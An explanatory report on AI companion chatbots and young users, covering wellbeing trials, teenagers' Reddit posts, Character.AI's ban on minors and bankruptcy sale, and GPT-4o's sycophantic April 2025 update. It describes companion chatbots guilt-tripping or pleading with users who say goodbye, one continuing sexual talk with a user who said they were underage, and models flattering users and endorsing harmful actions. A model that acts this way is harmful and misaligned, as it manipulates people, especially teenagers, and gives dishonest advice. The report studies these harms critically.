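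The adjustment for time makes even these small effects hard to interpret. People used the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. If an engaging voice leads to longer conversations, and longer conversations foster dependence, comparing people who talked for equally long hides part of the voice's effect. The researchers also first measured dependence only after a week of use, so they would have missed any that formed in the first few days.

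Time spent was a better predictor of how people fared. Those who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and with less social contact, even after adjustment for their earlier scores. OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), gives a correlation of -0.22 between time spent and the change in social contact. Squared, this means time spent accounts for roughly 5% of the differences between people in how their social contact changed. The changes were clearest among the heaviest users.

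People chose how long to talk, so this association does not show that long conversations caused the harm. Those with less social contact at the start tended to use ChatGPT slightly more. Adjusting for starting scores reduces this problem but cannot account for what happened during the month. If someone's flatmate moves out in the second week, they may talk to ChatGPT more and see fewer people, although the chatbot caused neither change. To test whether time itself matters, researchers would have to assign some people to longer daily use and others to shorter.

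Across all participants, loneliness and social contact fell slightly. The trial had no group without AI, so the cause could have been the season or a holiday. More than 60% of the 2,539 people recruited did not complete the study, so the results may not hold for people who lose interest in a chatbot or whose lives become too difficult for daily questionnaires.

### A later trial that varied how friendly the chatbot was

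The University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute ran a larger trial that tested the relational style more directly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study.

To vary the style, the researchers first found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They then added or subtracted this pattern while the model was writing its replies:

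h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's normal internal state, v is the pattern and λ sets its strength. At λ = 1 the chatbot was intensely friendly, at λ = 0 it behaved as usual and at λ = -1 it was cold and formal. Users can't easily undo this change, whereas they can sometimes get a chatbot to ignore a written instruction to be friendly.

The table shows the average difference between the friendlier versions (λ above 0) and the more distant ones (λ below 0). The first five rows use scales from 0 to 100.

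| Outcome | Friendlier minus more distant |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Relying on the chatbot between sessions | +2.7 points |
| Finding the chatbot helpful | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

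The friendlier versions therefore increased attachment with no detectable benefit or harm to wellbeing. For emotional health, the margin of error was only 0.05 standard deviations either way, so an average effect large enough for anyone to notice is unlikely. A few people could still have done badly without changing the average much.

The friendly style also became less appealing over time. People rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues warn that companies often train models on people's ratings of single conversations, when friendliness is most attractive. Attachment peaked at moderate friendliness (λ = 0.5) and fell when the chatbot became gushing. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, not far below the peak.

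The researchers also looked for people who grew sadder at parting from the chatbot while liking it less, which they regard as an early sign of dependency. This pattern appeared in 23% of participants. For every 23 people who used a friendlier version instead of a distant one, about one additional person showed the pattern. This evidence is weaker than the averages because sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and such an increase is not a clinical symptom.

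Trials with other comparison groups have had mixed results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews a six-week study in which college students with a wellbeing chatbot fared better than students without one. In another study, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. The year-long study of Character.AI users, in which continued companionship use predicted lower wellbeing, lasted much longer than any of these trials but did not randomly assign participants. It is still unknown whether chatbots cause teenagers long-term harm.

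### What teenagers wrote about their companions

Researchers in the trials assigned people a chatbot and often a topic. Teenagers who form attachments to chatbots choose both themselves, and many describe the experience on Reddit, a site of public discussion forums. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, collected 895,600 posts from 260 AI-related forums. They searched for terms about attachment, distress and overuse, which narrowed the set to 9,884 posts. They then used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify whether each writer was probably aged 13 to 17, based on clues such as a stated age, exams or parents' rules.

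In a check of 1,000 posts, 95% of those the model labelled as teen-relevant were relevant, but it missed about a quarter of the relevant posts. The researchers removed duplicates and very short posts, and had the model extract passages word for word. This left 17,053 passages from 3,930 posts. Software grouped similar passages. Two of the researchers then read the groups, discarded or merged some, and settled on 53 topics under seven broader themes.

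These posts cannot show how common attachment is, because the search favoured posts that combined attachment with distress, and happy users have less reason to write about giving up a chatbot. Nobody verified the writers' ages. The posts are more useful for showing how attachment can develop and what it feels like. The researchers paraphrased the examples they published to protect the writers' privacy.

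Many users described benefits. They could raise a problem at once, without fear of being judged, instead of waiting for a parent, a friend or an appointment. One user tried out different pronouns in a chat and came to understand their gender better. Another practised romantic conversations and then told a crush how they felt. Some who could not talk directly about panic or painful memories could describe them through a fictional scene.

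Namvarpour and colleagues attribute the attachment to three features that together make a relationship seem mutual:

- The chatbot replies to what the user has just said, at any hour, so it seems to be paying attention.
- Its memory of earlier chats gives the two a shared past. Users corrected forgotten details, saved old conversations and sometimes grieved when an update changed a familiar character.
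- A stable name, manner and apparent feelings make it seem like someone in particular.

Companion chatbots have personalities, answer users and remember them, whereas characters in novels cannot answer and early chatbots did not remember users. Having all three features may explain why the same app could comfort a user one evening and make them feel guilty the next. This is an interpretation of the posts, and the researchers did not test it by removing one feature at a time.

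The Oxford trial tested memory, and the result doesn't fit easily with this account. Participants readily noticed whether the chatbot remembered their earlier chats, yet memory had little or no effect on most outcomes. This may be because a relational style creates an impression of memory by itself. People who used the friendlier versions without memory still thought the chatbot knew them better than users of the distant versions did. Memory may also matter mainly when a character loses it after months of chats with the same person, which a four-week trial could not show.

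Some users described serious problems. One gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another kept choosing the chatbot over revising for upcoming exams. A third did well in difficult classes but wasn't happy about it, because they were thinking about the chatbot during lessons. Some kept paying for subscriptions because they could not bear to lose access. One user set up a character as a parent figure, but the chatbot kept turning the relationship sexual. Another wrote that a chatbot began flirting during a roleplay and continued with sexual language after they said they were underage.

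Users felt much of this distress even though they knew the chatbot was artificial. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Another had a panic attack when the site was down. Readers also cry over fictional deaths, but chatbots, unlike characters in books, can ask users to stay. The posts show that knowing a chatbot is artificial does not protect everyone. They cannot show how often it does protect people, since those people would have had little to write about.

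De Freitas suggests that some companion chatbots appeal both to the wish for comfort and to the wish to look after someone in distress. A user who tries to leave then gives up comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need. This would explain the guilt that some teenagers described. Adolescents may be particularly susceptible, but De Freitas presents the theory as something to test.

### How many users show signs of attachment

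Severe attachment seems to affect a small share of people who use general-purpose assistants. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company looks for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Phang and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025, and 0.15% of 400 million would be about 600,000 people.

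Attachment this rare is hard to measure, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose that 1,000 in every million users are attached, and that a detector catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 800 people correctly and 999 by mistake, and miss 200 who were attached. The true figure could therefore be well below or above 0.15%. OpenAI gives no separate estimate for teenagers, and a one-week count misses people whose messages show attachment only in other weeks.

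Emotional conversation is much more common than these signs of attachment. In the Oxford trial's opening survey, 33% of British adults had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Phang and colleagues also analysed conversations from about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Even among these users, most rarely or never showed any given emotional sign, such as affection for the chatbot. A small group showed some of these signs in more than half of their conversations, and averages across all users can hide what happens to such a group.

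OpenAI says that after an update in October 2025, about 80% fewer of its chatbot's replies fell short of the company's standards on emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. These figures measure the chatbot's replies, not whether users became less attached to it.

The company's example of a good reply shows how hard it is to get the style right. When a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people, the chatbot sensibly encourages human connection and asks what makes talking to people harder. But it also says it is "really glad" the user enjoys their conversations and that it can "be here anytime", which is similar to the language that made adolescents feel emotionally close to the relational chatbot.

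### Plain style, memory, reminders and leaving

The evidence supports a plainer style for teenagers, though not a cold one. In the Oxford trial, people found the more distant versions just as helpful and came to like them better over the month. But the adolescents' ratings and the adults' experience suggest that a very stiff chatbot has drawbacks. A sensible default would be to respond kindly to the problem without claiming to have feelings, to have been through the same thing or to be loyal forever. This is a reasonable inference from the trials, but researchers still need to test it with teenagers over several weeks.

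A company that makes its chatbot less friendly might have to accept less use. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people spent about 11% longer each day with the engaging voice than with the neutral one, which gives a company that rewards engagement a reason to prefer the engaging voice. If only one company adopts the safeguard, some teenagers who dislike the plainer chatbot may switch to a competitor's chatbot without the safeguard.

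Namvarpour and colleagues want users to be able to inspect, correct, delete and export what a chatbot remembers. Privacy and avoiding sudden loss are stronger reasons for these controls than preventing attachment, since switching memory off had little effect in the Oxford trial. The researchers acknowledge that exporting a companion's history might even strengthen an attachment by making the companion feel more like the user's own.

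Reminders that the user is talking to AI can correct a false belief, which may help younger children in particular. They are unlikely to help a teenager who already knows the chatbot is artificial and feels guilty anyway. It would make more sense to stop the chatbot from acting hurt, because a reminder shown above a plea to stay does not remove the pressure. Break reminders are similarly weak if the chatbot responds to a goodbye with a new reason to continue, as some companion apps do.

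Ending use considerately means letting a conversation finish when the user wants to stop, and giving notice before a familiar character changes or disappears. At the end of the Oxford trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, although it took extra time. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. This is a little evidence that the manner of parting matters, and a brief, friendly farewell seems better than a curt one, provided it doesn't ask the user to stay.

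Someone else often decides when a teenager stops using a chatbot. Several of the Reddit users accepted that minors needed protection, especially from sexual content, but objected when an age limit cut off their access to a chatbot they had used to cope. They asked for limits specifically on sexual content, and for time to adjust and alternatives where access had to end.

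## Character.AI: a companion service that closed its chats to minors

In November 2025, after a year of lawsuits and political pressure, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, the service's main attraction. The ban probably cost the company little, because only about one in ten of its American accounts belonged to a declared minor. The company filed for bankruptcy less than a year later, but it had been struggling to make a profit long before the ban.

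### A business built on long conversations

On Character.AI, people create characters with distinct personalities and publish them for others to talk to. The characters range from video-game heroes to imitations of celebrities, and some pose as therapists or doctors. Former Google researchers founded the company in 2021, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

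The company sold subscriptions, added advertising in mid-2025 and introduced in-app purchases in early 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives revenue figures from the news site 404 Media's report on a court declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. Subscriptions brought in $2.8 million in their best month, and revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month.

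Character.AI's users come for the conversation itself. A user who reaches a time limit halfway through a story gets less of what they wanted, sees fewer adverts and has less reason to renew a subscription. A company that sells finished tasks can instead benefit from saving users time. For example, a tool that summarises lecture notes is more attractive to subscribers if it takes one minute instead of ten.

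But long conversations also cost the company money, because it pays for computing whenever a chatbot replies. Its computing bill averaged $10 million a month in 2025, nearly twice its highest monthly revenue. A subscriber who chats for three hours pays the same flat fee as one who chats for ten minutes but costs more to serve. Limiting use might therefore have saved money at first, at the risk of losing the paying customers and growth the company needed.

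There is little public evidence on how long people spend on Character.AI. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) write in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that many companion apps have session lengths rivalling those of gaming platforms, but lose many users in the long run. When Character.AI announced its ban, it first limited minors to two hours of chat a day, which suggests that some of them were chatting for longer.

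The share of minors is better documented. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) quotes California's attorney general as saying that the service has more than 21 million American accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belong to minors. That count covers accounts whose holders gave an age under 18. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that state attorneys general believe the company may have recorded many other children as adults. The true share is therefore probably above 10%, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

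### Emotional pressure when users say goodbye

The incentive to prolong conversations is easiest to study when a user tries to end one. De Freitas and colleagues tested six companion apps by having GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times per app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply used emotional pressure, such as by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

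Replies on PolyBuzz did so 59% of the time, on Talkie 57%, on Replika 31%, on Character.AI 26.5% and on Chai 13.5%. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. Replies on the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never did. With 200 replies per app, the margin of error for Character.AI is about six percentage points.

The researchers see the contrast with Flourish as a sign that an app's purpose shapes its replies. That is plausible, but the audit can't show that any company wrote or intended these replies. Users create many of Character.AI's characters, and a possessive villain who won't let the user leave may be staying in role. The company could still have tested for such replies and trained its model to avoid them.

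To test how the replies affect people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or with one of five kinds of pressure found in the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one such exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows the averages from both experiments.

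| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hinting at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
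| Pleading that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five kinds of pressure kept people chatting longer. De Freitas and colleagues describe the increase as up to 14-fold, but the baseline is low because hardly anyone sends another message after a neutral farewell. The most effective reply added 82 seconds to the chat.

The hint kept people chatting because it made them curious, not because they were enjoying themselves. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words, but not why they spent more time, which suggests that angry users wrote a few sharp replies and left. In 250 of the continued conversations, which the researchers read, 75% of users repeated that they were leaving and 43% replied politely. One user answered the chatbot's pleas with reassurance.

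For a company, the hint is the most tempting of these tactics because it kept people longest without detectably increasing their intention to quit. The pleading and the grabbed arm increased that intention by 24 and 28 points. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations might therefore remove the crudest lines and keep the most effective one.

Guilt had no detectable role, but these adults had talked with Jessie for only 15 minutes, while the teenagers on Reddit who felt guilty about leaving a companion had often used it for months. The experiments did not include minors or people already attached to a chatbot, so the effect on those groups could be considerably larger.

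### From the first lawsuit to the ban

In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's death by suicide. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and that the company had released a product it knew was dangerous for children. A family in Texas sued that December, also naming the company's co-founders and Google.

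Character.AI introduced milder safeguards before it closed its chats to minors. Dataconomy lists a tool that gives parents some insight into their child's use, a filtered set of characters for minors, restrictions on romantic dialogue, and notices about time spent. Use by under-18s fell noticeably afterwards. The safeguards may have made the service less appealing to teenagers, but the publicity about the lawsuits could have had the same effect.

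In May 2025, the judge in the Garcia case allowed most of it to proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The company asked to appeal immediately, arguing that its users have a constitutional right to receive information from AI, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025). The judge had decided only that the claims that went ahead could succeed if the alleged facts were true, not that the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

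Political pressure grew that September. A mother testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) about her son's use of Character.AI. She said he had become paranoid and isolated, lost 20 pounds and cut his arm in front of his family, and that the service's chatbots had exposed him to sexual exploitation for months. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, also ordered makers of companion chatbots to hand over information about their products.

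On 29 October, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reports that the two-hour daily limit would shrink in the meantime, and that the company was also launching a system to check users' ages. Minors could still make videos and stories with characters. The company later introduced "Stories", in which teenagers choose characters and make decisions as a structured plot unfolds. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* reports that safety advocates were unconvinced.

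Character.AI still faced lawsuits after the ban. In January 2026, it and Google agreed to settle the Garcia case and several others on undisclosed terms. A settlement is not an admission of fault, and the Garcia case ended before a court could decide whether the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death. That same month, Kentucky filed what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes as the first chatbot-harm case by a state. In the complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the company designed its characters, some taken from children's programmes such as *Bluey*, to entice children in a way that put engagement above their wellbeing.

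### Why the company acted

In its announcement, Character.AI apologised to its teenage users and said it was responding to questions about how teenagers do, and should, interact with the technology. Giella quotes a statement in which the company also called the steps "more conservative than our peers". A company facing lawsuits is unlikely to say that it acted because its lawyers insisted, so its explanation reveals little about its motives.

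The timing of the ban fits more than one cause. The Garcia suit had already been running for a year, so that suit alone was evidently not enough to prompt it. But the May ruling had made a trial more likely, other families had sued since, and the Senate hearing took place only six weeks before the announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the decision to both lawmakers and lawsuits.

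The company's reputation with other businesses was also at risk. In 2025, Disney demanded that it remove Disney characters. According to the Kentucky complaint, Disney alleged that the chatbots were sometimes sexually exploitative and were damaging Disney's goodwill. Character.AI had begun selling advertising a few months before the ban, and advertisers may have had similar worries, though there is no direct evidence that they did.

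The small share of minors helps explain why the company could afford a ban, but not why it imposed one that October. If minors had brought in a tenth of its revenue, in line with their share of accounts, a ban would have cost it about $0.5 million in its best month. Lower computing costs would have offset some of that.

These influences are hard to separate because each strengthens the others. A lawsuit draws press coverage, which attracts senators' attention and worries business partners. Internal documents might show what the board feared most, and a trial in the Garcia case could have made some of them public, but the parties settled.

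The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which represented Garcia, objected that the ban left in place the design features that foster emotional dependence, for adults as well as children. If the company had concluded that those features were harmful in general, it would presumably have changed them for everyone. The ban therefore looks more like a response to the legal and political risks of serving children, although the company may have believed that adults should decide for themselves.

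### The case against cutting teenagers off

Some of the company's strongest critics worried about the ban too. In the same statement, the Tech Justice Law Project warned about cutting off young users who had already become emotionally dependent. As the ban took effect, Jones reported that teenagers were unhappy about losing the chats (*Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*). Earlier, when Replika removed erotic roleplay, users described reactions resembling grief even though they could still talk to their companions, according to De Freitas and colleagues.

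Four weeks of shrinking limits is better than an overnight cut-off, but it is short for someone who has confided in a character every day for a year. Losing that character mainly harms existing users, while a ban also protects children who have not yet formed an attachment. A company could get most of the benefit with less harm by closing open-ended chat to new under-18 accounts at once and giving existing under-18 users several months to wind down, with help for those who struggle.

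A ban may also send teenagers to less careful services, and they have many to choose from. Companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). One companion app, PolyBuzz, advertises its chats as "Free, Private, and Unrestricted".

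The farewell audit allows a rough estimate of how many teenagers would have to move to other apps to undo the ban's benefit. Suppose 100 teenagers each say goodbye to a chatbot once a day. On Character.AI, about 27 would get a reply that used emotional pressure, and on PolyBuzz or Talkie about 58 would. If all 100 left Character.AI and either gave up companion chatbots or moved to one of those two apps, the ban would reduce the number of such replies as long as fewer than about 46 moved. This estimate covers only one kind of harm, and the share who moved is unknown. Some may have gone to Chai, where such replies were rarer.

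Others may have stayed by passing as adults. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) notes that child safety advocates praised the ban, but the announcement raised questions about the planned age checks. A 15-year-old misclassified as an adult also loses the filtered characters and other protections for minors. Strict age checks reduce this problem, but they require users to prove their age to a company that already holds their private conversations.

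### Bankruptcy and the sale of the chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that the service would close if no suitable buyer came forward. The company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

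The company's admissions in the filings are about its finances, not about whether its chatbots harmed anyone. Adams declared that the company had struggled with profitability "at all times". In the first eight months of 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Even its best month's revenue would have fallen $4.2 million short of that, before any legal costs. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company said its legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable even without them. The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that protecting minors ruins a companion service.

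The sale raised a new problem for young users because their conversations were among the assets. Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with "therapist" characters, and the company had assigned a risk score to users it flagged. In October, 40 attorneys general listed nine conditions for any buyer. These included effective age checks, the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors and lawyers, and a ban on using the chats to train models in ways users had not agreed to.

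In November, the company signed a $10 million contract with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm formed days earlier, as an opening bid for the auction. The contract required a court order that would let the chats move without users' fresh consent and free the buyer from liability for past conversations (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Character.AI's promises about privacy and age checks would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made no such promises for the period afterwards.

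*Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that Oregon's attorney general obtained a court-appointed monitor to review the transfer of personal data. A coalition of 42 attorneys general then asked the court to stop the auction of the chats. They cited the privacy policy, in which the company had told users that it did not sell personal information for money.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid of more than $32 million. Of this, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay a further $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company states that adults' accounts and chat histories will move with the service, but the buyer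 will not receive under-18 users' accounts or data.

This exclusion protects declared minors much better than the original plan, but it depends on the same age records as the ban. If a 14-year-old signed up as a 20-year-old and the company never noticed, the chats will move with the adult accounts. The exclusion also appears to depend on users' current ages, so it would not cover someone who confided in a character at 16 and has since turned 18. The company did not say in its announcement what will happen to the data the buyer does not receive. The sale still needs approval from the bankruptcy court, which has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

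## GPT-4o: a model tuned to please its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the chatbot flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Unlike Character.AI, OpenAI had not set out to build a companion. The flattery came at least partly from training the model on what users liked. Some of OpenAI's testers had noticed something was wrong, but the company released the update anyway because users who tried it liked it.

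### How approval becomes part of training

A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good example replies. In a third stage, reinforcement learning, it writes replies to prompts and receives a score for each. Training then makes the model more likely to write high-scoring replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company scores, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The company calls these measures reward signals, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

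Users' approval can affect the score through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below ChatGPT's replies. Replies the model writes during training have no user ratings, so developers usually train a second model on past ratings to predict how people would rate them.

Suppose a 16-year-old asks whether a short story is ready for a competition. A candid reply praises the dialogue but explains that the ending makes no sense. A flattering reply calls the story brilliant and tells the writer to send it in. The table gives both replies invented marks out of ten and combines them with this formula:

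reward = 4 × quality + a × approval

| Reply | Quality | Approval | Reward when a = 1 | Reward when a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 9 | 5 | 41 | 56 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 33 | 60 |

The candid reply wins when approval has a weight of 1. At a weight of 3 the two replies tie at 51, and above that the flattering one wins. Quality keeps its weight of 4 throughout, so nobody has to decide that it matters less, but its share of the total weight falls from 80% to 50% as developers give approval more weight. A single win barely changes the model, but a small, consistent advantage for flattery over many prompts can change how it usually replies.

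Approval is still useful information. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people click right after reading a reply, and the young writer won't hear from the judges for months.

### The April update and the overruled testers

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a second account, published on 2 May, it explained that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and did not say how it had weighted the reward signals.

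Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests of abilities such as mathematics, coding and chat. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions and behaviour of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for the model already discouraged it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

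New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They write that the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company by April. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI mentions that A/B tests track "usage patterns", but does not say in either of its accounts that HH raised the return rate.

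The accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be describing the same complaint, since excessive praise is partly a matter of tone. But if the employees are right, the company launched HH after its own specialists had identified the problem.

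The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. People quickly began to mock it. When one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The restored version, from late March, was milder but still sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. Going back further would have reduced the flattery, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

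OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. Its competitor Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

### How often models take the user's side

Other companies' models also flattered users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

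One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts whose writers the forum's voters had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In one example, someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. Fortune (2026) quotes a popular human answer, which explained that the park has no bins because visitors should take their rubbish with them. Another set of prompts described harmful actions, such as lying or forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

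The headline figure of 49% may understate the gap between models and people. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and Cheng and colleagues reported that the models' rate was 48% higher. If that is a relative increase, the models endorsed about 58% of actions. But the researchers' chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, and The Decoder reads these labels, which range from 38 to 55, as percentage points. That reading fits the labels better, and it implies that the average model endorsed about 87% of actions, more than twice the human rate.

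These percentages cover only replies that took a clear side. For the 3,027 requests for advice, the typical model gave about 885 such replies, less than a third. Many of the others may have been balanced or practical. The human rate for the Reddit posts was also zero because the researchers picked only posts that the voters had condemned. Another group of readers would probably have defended a few of the writers. It is still hard to explain the models' agreement with half of the writers as ordinary disagreement.

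### What flattering replies do to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set either to endorse their actions or to disapprove of them. The table shows how the group with the endorsing chatbot differed from the other group on seven-point scales.

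| Rating after the conversation | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | -0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 |
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 |

Across the experiments, trust rose by roughly 6% to 9% and the stated likelihood of returning by 13%. The 13% is a rise in the average rating, not in the number of people who would return. It fits what employees said about HH, that people came back to it more often. HH also differed from the previous version in other ways, so neither result proves that flattery alone increases use outside an experiment.

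People also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. The approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

A warm, human-like tone made no detectable difference to people's judgement of the conflict. A plainer style may therefore reduce emotional attachment without making advice any more honest. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a human, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

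The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery and how much, if any, came from disapproval making people more willing to apologise. The participants' average age was 38, and the researchers measured what people intended to do after one conversation. A teenager who asks a chatbot about every quarrel for a year might grow more self-righteous, or notice that it always agrees and stop taking it seriously.

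### GPT-5 and the users who missed GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. That October, Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental-health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the MIT lab behind the month-long ChatGPT trial found GPT-5 much improved in simulated mental-health crises, but it still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

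These findings do not show how readily GPT-5 sides with users in ordinary quarrels. OpenAI has also released several newer models since then, so the 49% from Cheng and colleagues describes GPT-4o's generation, not current models. Researchers could test today's models on the same prompts, which would be a better guide than the general impression that newer models are less gushing.

OpenAI abruptly removed its older models when it launched GPT-5, and VentureBeat reported that some users were openly dismayed. Others told the company the new model was colder and they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o. In October, Altman said that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and users could now choose a personality for ChatGPT, including a "friendly" one.

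That same month, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. These documents are the clearest evidence that the safer model had a commercial cost. They do not show that OpenAI made the model more flattering to meet the goal, since it could also have tried to attract users with better search or new features.

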